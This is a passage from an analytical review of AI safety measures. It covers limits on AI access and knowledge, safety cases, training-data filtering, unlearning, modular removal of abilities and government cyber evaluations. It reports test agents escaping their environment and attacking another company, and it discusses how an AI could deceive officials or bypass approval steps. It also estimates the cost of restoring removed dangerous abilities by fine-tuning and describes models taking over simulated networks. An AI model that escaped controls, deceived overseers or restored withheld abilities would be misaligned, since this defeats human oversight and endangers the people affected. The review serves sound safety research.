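The simulations assume that a test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is, which Luuk calls the model's strongest assumption. A superintelligence might find ways to test many ideas at once, or build an instrument that makes later tests quicker. Luuk replies that it would have to test the new method too, which is right, but it might have to do so only once. Suppose a project needs 100 tests of 100 days each, run one after another, for a total of 10,000 days. If the agent uses the first ten to develop an instrument that cuts each later test to 10 days, the project takes 1,900 days. Luuk concedes that the model does not capture such gains.

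Running experiments in parallel could also help. Luuk answers that a thousand laboratories can test more ideas in a year than one can, but a five-year trial would still take five years. The laboratories would also need staff, equipment and permission, all of which people can withhold.

The simulated authorization steps leave out both the main benefit and the main weakness of real ones. Nobody refuses permission, so the agent only has to wait, whereas a real official might stop a dangerous plan altogether. The agent also cannot bypass a step, whereas a real agent might break into the approval system or deceive the official.

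Luuk grants that the argument is weaker where everything happens on computers. An agent can run thousands of tests before anyone notices, and may act the moment it gains access. His examples are financial transfers at machine speed and changes to cloud computers made with valid credentials. Here he recommends putting "physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or the approval of several people before an important action. This would deliberately slow part of the digital world, and he expects companies to resist because they profit from agents that can do many things without waiting.

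### Replies to the objections

Luuk accepts that lowering intelligence delayed progress in every scenario, but still prefers other limits for several reasons. One is that if an AI improves very fast, nobody can reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly enough for people to intervene, limits on knowledge and access also have time to work. But a developer can limit intelligence in advance by never training the stronger model, as Aguirre's caps on computation are meant to ensure. Limits on access also have to be in place in advance, so speed gives neither kind of limit an advantage.

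Luuk also borrows Bostrom's objection that stunting makes a system less useful and that somebody else will build the stronger one. Restricting access also makes a system less useful, for example when an assistant has to ask before every action. The prospect of somebody else building a stronger system is a serious problem for any developer who acts alone.

His best reason is that a cap on intelligence does not limit the other two terms of his formula. A fairly stupid program can black out a country if it has authority over the power grid, and it can follow a reliable recipe if it has the right equipment. Developers would have to restrict access in these cases even if they could cap intelligence perfectly.

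Another objection is that every complex system has some flaw that gives access to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence will find it. If so, Luuk says, access limits are futile and only alignment can help. He denies that this follows from superintelligence alone. The agent would have to find the flaw, have the information and permissions needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this depends on how that particular system is built. This is a fair answer to the claim that every barrier must fail, but the operators of each barrier still have to show that theirs will hold.

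A superintelligence might instead talk people into giving it access. Luuk proposes dividing authority so that persuading one person is not enough. If launching a rocket requires two officers who confirm each other's identity over a separate channel, an AI has to deceive both and tamper with the channel. With a million attempts it might eventually succeed against a careless organisation, but a careful one would probably notice the attempts long before that.

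Existing knowledge may already be enough for a catastrophe, in which case withholding knowledge from an AI with internet access would achieve little. Luuk replies that limits on action then become more important. Bostrom worries that a superintelligence could work out missing facts by pure reasoning. Limits on action matter here too, because a theorem gives nobody power over the physical world until someone builds something with it, which requires access.

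### Teaching a strong learner very little

An earlier proposal, Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), would keep all of an AI's intelligence but remove nearly all of its knowledge. It starts from the observation that a baby can learn any language but knows none, so the ability to learn is separable from what has been learned, at least in people. No one, however intelligent, can guess the vocabulary of Chinese without encountering some Chinese.

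Drexler assumes that AI systems can, by then, improve other AI systems. Developers would tell one of them to rewrite an AI as compactly as possible, as measured by minimum description length (MDL), while keeping its ability to learn. The rewritten system should lose its vocabulary, its facts about the world and any plans it had formed, because these take up space and are not needed for learning. This differs from the distillation discussed earlier, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers.

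Developers would then teach separate copies one subject each. One copy might become a superhuman designer of hypersonic aircraft while knowing nothing of language or politics. After every task, developers could restore the copy to an earlier saved state so that it did not gradually learn about the world from its work. To get a more useful system, they could connect several specialists and have another translate between them and the users.

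This approach is weakest where a system can infer things it wasn't taught. Drexler says that people can sometimes set clear bounds on what a system could work out from what it was taught, but that these bounds may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" when the system has everyday knowledge of the world. A system that designs aircraft, for example, has to know about air pressure and gravity, and perhaps about the size of the passengers. Specialist systems could also form an effectively unlimited system when combined, as could the AI services Drexler later proposed.

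The plan would be difficult to apply to current general-purpose models, which learn to reason from the same broad collections of text that give them their knowledge. Their developers therefore have no model to start from that reasons well but has little knowledge. Even if they did, whoever held that model could teach it anything they liked. Whether developers can instead remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model is a separate question.

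### Limits in safety cases

Developers who rely on limited access or knowledge have to convince others that the limits are real. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims made in AI safety cases. One family, which it calls capability-limited claims, consists of claims that a system is safe because there is something it cannot do.

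| What the limit restricts | A typical claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Physical action | The system cannot send commands to industrial equipment | Another program passes its output to the equipment |
| Access | It cannot connect to the internet or outside databases | Someone leaves a connection open by mistake |
| Tools | It can run only approved tools in an isolated environment | An approved tool can do more than its assessors knew |
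| Kind of data | It handles text and cannot read or produce images | An update adds images |
| Knowledge | It cannot retrieve or deduce anything outside an approved body of knowledge | It infers a missing fact |
| Goals | It cannot start tasks or change its own settings without human instruction | Training did not instil the restraint |

Lee and colleagues call the first four control-based because they depend on the design around the model, and the other two intrinsic because they depend on the model itself. A filter that blocks dangerous answers supports a control-based claim, even if users see only a polite refusal.

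Control-based and intrinsic claims require different arguments. For a control-based claim, a developer may admit that the system could cause serious harm and argue that restrictions stop it from using that ability. The developer must then also promise that nobody will modify the system to unlock the ability and that nobody will steal its weights. The holder of the system can break the first promise at any time. An intrinsic claim can be much stronger, because in its full form it means that the system could not cause serious harm however anyone modified or used it. But the example that Lee and colleagues give also cites training that makes the system refuse forbidden requests in tested scenarios, which is far weaker evidence because such training often suppresses an ability without removing it.

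Control-based claims often have simple logic. If a system has no connection to any outside network, it cannot send secret data over one. The only doubts are whether the system really has no connection and whether it will still have none next month. Lee and colleagues want inspectors to examine the mechanism or have people attack it, and to do so again when the system changes. Yet at most about 10% of the studies they reviewed linked claims to monitoring after release. In one of their examples, a monitoring system detects and records incidents within 24 hours. That may be quick enough for a program that assesses documents, but an agent that works at digital speed could do a great deal of damage in a day.

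Safety cases also rely on several barriers in a row. If each of two barriers fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. This calculation may hold for accidents, but it will not hold for an agent that is looking for a way out, because the agent can keep trying until it finds a weakness that both barriers share.

### Agents that left their test environment

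In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI acted outside their intended environment and attacked another company's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident. Control-based claims are about situations like this one, because the testers were relying on limits placed outside the model.

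The incident is strong evidence that such limits can fail with current agents. In Luuk's terms, the agents increased their own control, which his definitions allow but his simulated agents cannot do. The incident also shows why it is difficult to treat limits on access and intelligence as separate. A boundary that reliably holds one agent may not hold a more capable one, so a developer who switches to a stronger model can no longer rely on earlier evidence that the boundary works. Restricting access therefore also depends on the agent not being capable enough to escape the restriction.

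To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, developers have to let it try to use that ability in a test environment. If they don't know how capable the model is, they don't know how secure the environment has to be, and they may learn that it wasn't secure enough only after the model has escaped. It would be safer to build the environment to contain a much more capable model than they expect.

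The incident supports Luuk's advice to put switches that only a person can turn by hand in front of the most dangerous actions. But it is only one incident, so it does not show that every boundary will fail. It also happened in the digital world, where Luuk expects his limits to be weakest, so it is little evidence of how well a hand-turned switch would work.

These switches have another advantage, which Luuk's paper doesn't develop. The holder of an AI controls its weights, its goals and its computers, but usually not the things it might attack. A power company can require two of its own engineers to approve a shutdown, no matter which AI or government asks for one. Such a limit binds the holder, anyone who steals the AI, and even a completely unrestricted AI, and nobody has to inspect a model. But it covers less than a limit on the AI would, because every power company, bank and laboratory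 has to set up its own, and a state can order the companies in its territory to hand over the keys.

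## Whether dangerous abilities can be taken out and kept out

Nobody can secure every laboratory and computer that an AI might attack, so developers would like to build an AI without dangerous abilities. Mateusz's Goldilocks Zone, Aguirre's tools and Drexler's specialists all require an AI that is strong in one field and weak in another. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can build such an AI that is also capable enough for a protective task, and the reason given on Arbital is that general architectures have no separate module for each ability. Recent experiments offer evidence on whether an AI can learn useful abilities without dangerous ones, and on whether removed abilities stay out.

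### Learning a narrow skill

The AI models that are best at programming can also answer questions about Roman history, cooking and medicine, though most of this knowledge is no use for writing software. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested whether a neural network sometimes has to learn a wide range of things to become good at a narrow task.

They trained small networks on an artificial task. Each input was a string of 64 zeros and ones, preceded by four digits that selected a problem. In each of four simple problems, the network had to determine whether four particular positions in the string held an odd or even number of ones. A harder problem required the same for all sixteen positions together. The network had to learn from examples which positions mattered.

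When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the harder problem alone, none had learned it after 2 billion examples. When the training also included the four simple problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the harder one, usually within 200 million examples. This is partly because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that can already solve the simple problems only has to combine their four answers.

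Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The experiment shows only that some narrow skills depend on simpler ones that a narrow set of examples doesn't teach. If a drug-designing AI needs general skill at mathematics and planning to become good at chemistry, its developers cannot leave those skills out, even though they would also help an attacker.

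A developer could instead train a general model and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues tried this with pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. They trained small networks on two unrelated families of problems, then deleted as many neurons as they could without losing skill at the first. A little retraining often brought back some skill at the second. Results varied a lot between networks, and in some the two skills were separate enough for pruning to remove one completely. After extra training that pushed the network to use fewer neurons, no amount of pruning and retraining brought the unwanted skill back.

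Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to make a specialist in the programming language Python. Pruning followed by a little retraining took less data than training a specialist of the same size from scratch. But deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. The model apparently had no distinct group of Python neurons, or at least none that the method could find. They did not test whether the smaller model had lost its other abilities, so their result supports pruning more as a way to save training data than as a way to make models safe.

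They leave open whether a model's generality comes from many separate skills or from one general method of solving problems. If the skills are separate, developers should be able to copy the ones they want into a specialist. If the skills all come from one method, a specialist as strong as the general model may be impossible to build.

### A common factor of ability

Comparing many models on many tests gives another kind of evidence. If a model's rank on a coding test doesn't help predict its rank on a biology test, the two abilities are probably easy to separate. If every test ranks the models in the same order, the scores may all depend on one general ability.

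The data from 2026 are closer to the second case. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on 10 widely used tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covered 19 models and five tests and put the figure at 90%.

A factor this strong makes lopsided models rare. Suppose one factor accounts for 75% of the variation on a typical test, and a model is two standard deviations above average on that factor. Its expected test score is then about 1.7 standard deviations above average, and individual models' scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.5. An average score would be about 3.5 of these smaller standard deviations below the expected one, which would hardly ever happen by accident.

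However, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, although a correlation in that analysis could be based on as few as five models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies in which the average correlations between tests were 0.56 and 0.73. Both studies found more than one factor. In the second, one factor affected every test, and another reflected reading, writing and knowledge of particular fields. Knowledge may therefore be partly separable from general ability.

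None of these correlations shows that abilities are inseparable. Developers nearly always try to make a model good at everything, and those with more money improve all its abilities at once. Rich countries tend to have both better hospitals and better roads, but a government could still stop building roads. To learn whether dangerous abilities can be separated from the others, somebody has to train a model without one of them and see what else it loses.

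### Three layers of control

Siddiqui and colleagues divide the methods for limiting a model's dangerous abilities into three layers. Data-based control changes what a model learns from, for example by filtering hazardous documents out of its training data. Learning-based control changes the model itself, usually after it has learned the unwanted material, and includes unlearning and training the model to refuse requests. System-based control surrounds the finished model with filters, monitors and rules about which tools it may use.

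Each layer has a different weakness. Filtering works fully only if the developer finds almost every document that contributes to the ability, and correcting an oversight requires training the model again. Learning-based methods can work with an incomplete set of examples, but later training may reverse their effects. Some system-based rules can guarantee, for example, that data from an untrusted source never triggers a bank payment, but they do nothing if someone runs the model outside that system. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore want developers to use all three layers together.

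The distinction between suppressing an ability and removing it matters most for the first two layers, because both are meant to change what the model can do. Researchers can partly tell the two apart by fine-tuning the model and measuring how quickly the ability returns. If it returns after a little training, particularly on unrelated text, the model probably still had most of what the ability requires.

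### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments on language models. They trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on about 550 billion tokens of text (words or parts of words). One model learned from all of the text, while the others learned from text filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons. The researchers then tested the models on related but fairly harmless knowledge to avoid testing for the dangerous kind.

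The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version discarded all of them, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the other version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, so the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

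The loss of hazardous knowledge was hard to measure because a model could score well above chance on the original multiple-choice test without having that knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

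The effect also lasted. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful subjects. This suggests that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge that filtering removed.

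Filtering did not help when somebody supplied the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading a short passage, and the filtered models did well when given the passage. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using such passages, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. A filtered model that can search the internet may therefore find what its developers withheld. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could search too, so the model adds little. That is true for facts that are easy to find and use, but much less so when an agent can read thousands of papers and combine their results.

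They also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information. This failed and often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because even false biology helped them recognise plausible answers.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive language. If they are right, persuasion would be very hard to filter out, because novels, advertisements, letters and court records all show people influencing one another. A developer might remove the details of a pathogen from an AI laboratory assistant's training data and lose little else, but removing everything that could teach it to manipulate the staff would leave very little text.

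### Filtering at larger scales

Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 only on English documents, but the model learned some basic French from phrases in a few of them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping knowledge of the neighbouring subject of biology.

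Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams, and one of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. It was slightly worse than an unfiltered model at biology and no worse at other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. A model trained with whole documents removed matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. These ratios don't measure how much computation an attacker would need, because an attacker can fine-tune on medical text directly, while the filtered models learned medicine only from text the filter missed.

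Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as they trained larger models, up to their maximum of 1.8 billion parameters. But filtering could also become less effective as models grow. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that it takes roughly the same number of bad documents to influence a large model as a small one. Larger models learn from more text, so if a filter misses the same fraction of bad documents, they see more of them. For example, a filter that misses one hazardous document in a hundred would let through ten from a collection containing 1,000, and a thousand from one containing 100,000. Whether that matters depends on how much a model can learn from the documents that get through, and nobody has measured this for hazardous knowledge in the largest models.

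A stricter filter misses less but discards more harmless text. Shilov and colleagues note that one of O'Brien's classifiers caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Developers can accept that loss when the unwanted subject is a small part of the data. The loss would be much greater for an AI intended for vaccine research, because most of its training data would come from the same field.

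Filtering also seems to protect some biological models much less well. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text, and developers can leave sequences out of the training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers reversed this filtering at relatively low cost. They withheld their models, data and fine-tuning code because the result might help someone misuse such models, and called for controls on access to models and data in addition to filtering.

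One possible reason for the difference is that all proteins follow the same physical rules, so a model trained on the permitted ones also learns most of what applies to the others. If so, isolated facts are the easiest knowledge to keep out of a model, and special cases of something it has learned well are the hardest. A protein model is about as narrow as a useful AI can be, so confining a system to one field does not make it easy to separate the dangerous abilities within that field from the useful ones.

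Developers of large models say little about what they filter. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and adult content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Filters like these improve privacy and decency, but they are not evidence that a model lacks a catastrophic ability.

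### Unlearning and its reversal

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to retrain it from scratch. Unlearning, which tries to remove the ability from the existing model, takes much less computation. In a typical method, the developer continues training the model until its internal activity becomes meaningless when it processes hazardous text but stays normal for other text.

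Removed abilities have often come back. Siddiqui and colleagues cite cases in which unlearned knowledge returned through deliberate attack, and others in which it returned by accident when someone fine-tuned the model for an unrelated purpose. Shilov and colleagues used a leading unlearning method to make a small model forget biology. Fine-tuning it on 13 million tokens of biology restored its performance to that of an ordinary model. A model that had never been trained on articles classified as biology needed 85 million tokens to reach the same level.

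Filtering's advantage over methods applied after training varies widely between experiments. The last column of the following comparison shows how much fine-tuning text a filtered model withstood or needed, as a multiple of the amount that defeated the method applied after training.

| Experiment | Size of model | Subject withheld | Advantage of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology relevant to weapons | More than 10 times |
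| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | About 6.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford, whole documents | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford, individual tokens | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times |

The subjects, filters and attacks all differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the gap between 1.5 and 13 for two models of the same size shows that filtering can provide different levels of safety. A regulator who required developers to filter their data would also have to specify how thoroughly.

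Suppressing a subject during the original training may work better than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and regularly interrupted the training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To bring a model of 1 billion parameters up to an ordinary model's performance, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The method keeps an ability out of the model and also makes it harder to add later, which is what a developer who publishes a model's weights would want. Across the sizes tested, larger models gained more resistance for a given loss in other subjects. It is not yet known whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger.

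### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

Arbital's point about general architectures applies when nobody intervenes in training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) showed that developers can make a network store what it learns about a subject in a chosen part of itself. Training slightly adjusts a network's parameters after each batch of examples. With gradient routing, a batch about the chosen subject adjusts mainly the parameters reserved for that subject. After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero, which should remove what the network learned about the subject.

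Shilov and colleagues improved the method and tested it on a model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of the network for biology and deleted it after training. An attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the missing knowledge, as many as for a model trained on data without biology or the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strict filtering did, but it required about 5% or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

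The method's main attraction is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once part of a network has specialised in a subject, it also tends to absorb unlabelled examples of that subject. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model that had learned from English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part reserved for Spanish, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens, which means less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network.

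*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once, using models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be turned on or off, so one model offers 16 combinations of abilities. A hospital, for example, might get virology without nuclear physics. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the modules preserved and removed subjects about as well as filtering did. The gap between ordinary and filtered models on the removed subjects grew with model size.

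Roland and colleagues measure removal by how far through its training an ordinary model would predict text on the missing subject equally well, so a lower score means more was removed. When they labelled only half the data, models with a module turned off scored 0.60 and filtered models scored 0.85. Turning off a module worked much better, but the model still performed as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Much of that performance probably comes from knowing how English works, not from knowing virology, so the score may understate what the model has lost. We also can't tell from it whether the model could still help somebody do harm.

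Roland and colleagues also tested resistance only against a weak attacker with about half a million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to restore part of the ability, as it would in a filtered model. They accept that perhaps no method can separate subjects that overlap heavily.

Whoever holds the complete model can turn a module on or off. Roland and colleagues found that gradually turning a module back on restored performance on its subject to the level of an ordinary model. A company can prevent its customers from turning the module on, and it can delete the module before publishing the weights. But if it keeps the complete model to serve trusted customers, its own executives can turn the module on, and so can a thief who copies the whole model. Shilov and colleagues count it as an advantage that one training run produces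 both a safe version and a knowledgeable one. This helps medicine and biosecurity, but it also means that the dangerous version exists.

### A hobbyist, a company and a state

O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is not very much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two advanced processors, or 34 processor-hours. If renting a processor costs $3 an hour, that comes to about $100, so anyone able to run the first 100 steps of fine-tuning could afford to run all 10,000.

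Suitable text is much harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 24,453 scientific documents from an existing collection. That collection, with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, although it was only a harmless substitute for text about real weapons. They suggest that the real text might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert help. They also say nobody yet understands how the effort put into such text relates to its effect on a model.

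If a better method raised the requirement twentyfold, the factor that Glarou and Jaggi found for medicine, the computation would still be cheap, at about $2,000, but the attacker would need about 6 billion tokens. That is roughly 490,000 documents, if they were as long as before and the model again went through each one twice. Anyone can download that many documents about medicine, but there may not be that many in the world on a narrow and secret subject. Most of the protection therefore comes from the scarcity of the text, and it disappears when the text is public. The protein data that researchers used to reverse filtering, for example, came from public sources.

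A hobbyist with a published model of this size can afford the computation but probably lacks the text and the expertise. A larger model would also cost more to alter. O'Brien and colleagues used about 1,800 times as much text for the original training as for the attack. At that ratio, fine-tuning a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $55,000. The true figure could be higher, because the filtered models resisted the attack. It could also be lower, because Rathi and Radford found that attacking a larger model takes a smaller share of its original training. Either way, the resistance should stop most hobbyists from altering a model themselves.

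People who want a removed ability may not have to restore it themselves. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so one skilled group that restores the ability can publish the result for everyone, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 0.5% chance of restoring a published model and releasing it, the chance that at least one would do so is more than 99%.

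A company could easily pay $55,000 for processors and $200,000 for text, and hire specialists to prepare the text. Resistance to fine-tuning would still delay the company by weeks or months. The company might also have to involve more employees, some of whom could object or report the work. That is a real benefit, because a company that could restore the ability by changing one setting would need nobody's help.

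The resistance does very little to stop a state with a weapons programme, which may already employ the experts and hold secret documents better than anything a developer filtered out. It does even less to stop a state or company that made the model, because that maker can train another one on unfiltered data. Removal therefore raises the ability threshold for outside users and most thieves, but hardly affects the threshold for a determined holder, which is usually the lowest of the four.

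### A model that works out what is missing

Filtering the data perfectly might not be enough, even if nobody fine-tunes the model. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that large models may be able to rebuild hazardous knowledge from harmless facts and general reasoning. They argue this without testing it in an experiment, and recommend controls around the model as the best defence.

How much removed knowledge a model can work out for itself depends on the kind of knowledge. Reasoning alone cannot supply arbitrary facts, such as Chinese vocabulary (Drexler's example), or facts that only an experiment can reveal. Software flaws are easier to work out, because a program's code contains most of what somebody needs to find them and a computer can test a guess in seconds. When Roland and colleagues removed the cybersecurity module, the rest of the model had still learned from a large amount of ordinary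 code. They measured how well it predicted research papers about cybersecurity, not whether it could find a flaw in a program. A model that programs well might find many flaws even if it had never read a paper on security.

A modest improvement in a model's reasoning could make it much more likely to fill in missing knowledge. If a dangerous method requires five missing ideas, and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it succeeds in about 3% of attempts. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 59% of attempts, and at 98% it succeeds in 90%. Where the model can check each idea before going on to the next, as it often can with software, even a model that is right half the time may succeed by trying repeatedly.

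The experiments so far provide little evidence about this danger, because none used a model that reasons nearly as well as the leading models of 2026. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it reached 50% on their original test. It had no training in following instructions or reasoning through long problems. Its failure to rediscover advanced biology is no evidence that a model capable of original research would also fail.

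The most relevant result is O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a filtered model can use hazardous knowledge well when the prompt contains it. A reasoning model writes down intermediate conclusions and builds on them, so if it derived a missing fact, it would be in much the same position as a model whose user had supplied the fact. Filtering would have delayed it only by the time the derivation took.

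A direct test would compare a strong reasoning model with and without knowledge of a subject, give both versions plenty of time, and measure how often the restricted one recovered what it lacked. Training two leading models for this would be very expensive, but with removable modules researchers could run the comparison on a single model. They could use a harmless subject, such as a branch of chemistry, and withhold both the facts and their best-known consequences. If the restricted version recovered the missing knowledge, the filter could not be relied on for knowledge of that kind. If it did not, the result would be reassuring only for that model and the time it was given, since a later model might need fewer clues.

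Until somebody runs such tests, a developer cannot conclude that a highly capable model lacks a dangerous ability just because its training data was clean. A company that hosts the model can monitor its written reasoning and stop the model if it begins to reconstruct forbidden material, provided the reasoning is legible and the company wants to intervene.

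## Whether limited AI can protect against unlimited AI

A limited AI that stayed within its bounds would still have to protect people from unlimited AIs. Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act is enough is about a single act that ends the danger. The tasks below are less ambitious, and defenders would probably need to do several of them at once.

| Protective task | Abilities it needs | What else those abilities could do |
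|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing software flaws | Reading code, working out how a program can fail, and writing a repair that breaks nothing else | Break into any system whose owner has not yet made the repair |
| Detecting pathogens | Recognising unusual genetic material in samples and telling an outbreak from ordinary variation | Fairly little, though the records could expose people's health or movements |
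| Countering pathogens | Predicting how a pathogen affects the body, and designing drugs or vaccines | Help design a more harmful pathogen |
| Proving software correct | Mathematics, programming, and stating exactly what a program should do | Help an attacker, because the point where a proof fails may reveal a flaw |
| Verifying an agreement not to build certain systems | Counting chips, comparing a data centre's declared work with its use of electricity, and spotting false records | Keep watch on businesses and political opponents |

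AI that detects pathogens is much less dangerous than AI that designs vaccines against them. If cases double every four days, a detection system that raises the alarm twelve days sooner does so when there are an eighth as many cases, and it needn't contain any knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Isolation, masks and air filters can then slow the outbreak without any AI. Designing a vaccine quickly takes the kind of biological knowledge that developers try to filter out of their models. Developers could therefore keep detection and vaccine design in separate systems and give far fewer people access to the vaccine system.

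A proof does not weaken as attackers improve. If a program provably never reveals a key to anyone without the password, even a superintelligence cannot get the key by sending the program cleverly chosen messages. P, the ability needed for protection, usually rises with the opponent's ability, but here it stays the same. However, a proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. It does not cover a fault in the chip that runs the program, or an employee who gives away the password. Most existing software also has no exact statement of what it should do, so people would have to write one before an AI could prove anything about it.

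### Finding a flaw to repair it or to exploit it

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and they often confirm it is real by exploiting it in a test. Attackers need the same skills, except for writing the repair.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level.

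AISI also builds simulated networks, where a model must combine many steps into a full attack. The first one Mythos Preview solved was "The Last Ones", a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Later results come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

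| Reported | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones, a weakly defended company | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

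AISI planted flaws in the networks before Zero Energy for the models to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, and experts had reviewed its security. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

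The test was easier than a real attack, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. No person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had switched off one of the standard Windows protections and the models' own safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it also said the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, and that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British companies' networks on their own.

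An organisation with access to the same model could test its own network for a similar price and repair the flaws it found. Whether that would be enough depends on who searches more thoroughly. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further with more computation, up to the limit of the test. Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must therefore spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

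Consider a program with 20 serious flaws. Defenders find and repair each with a probability of 90%, and an attacker finds each with a probability of 50%, all independently. The chance that a given flaw escapes the defenders and is known to the attacker is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. The attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is then

1 − 0.95²⁰,

or about 64%. If the defenders find 99% of the flaws, it falls to about 10%. Defenders thus have to be very thorough to be safe from a mediocre attacker. The independence assumption probably makes their position look worse than it is, because both sides tend to find the easiest flaws first. Defenders can also share costs, since one repair to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs it.

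### Repairs that reach users too late

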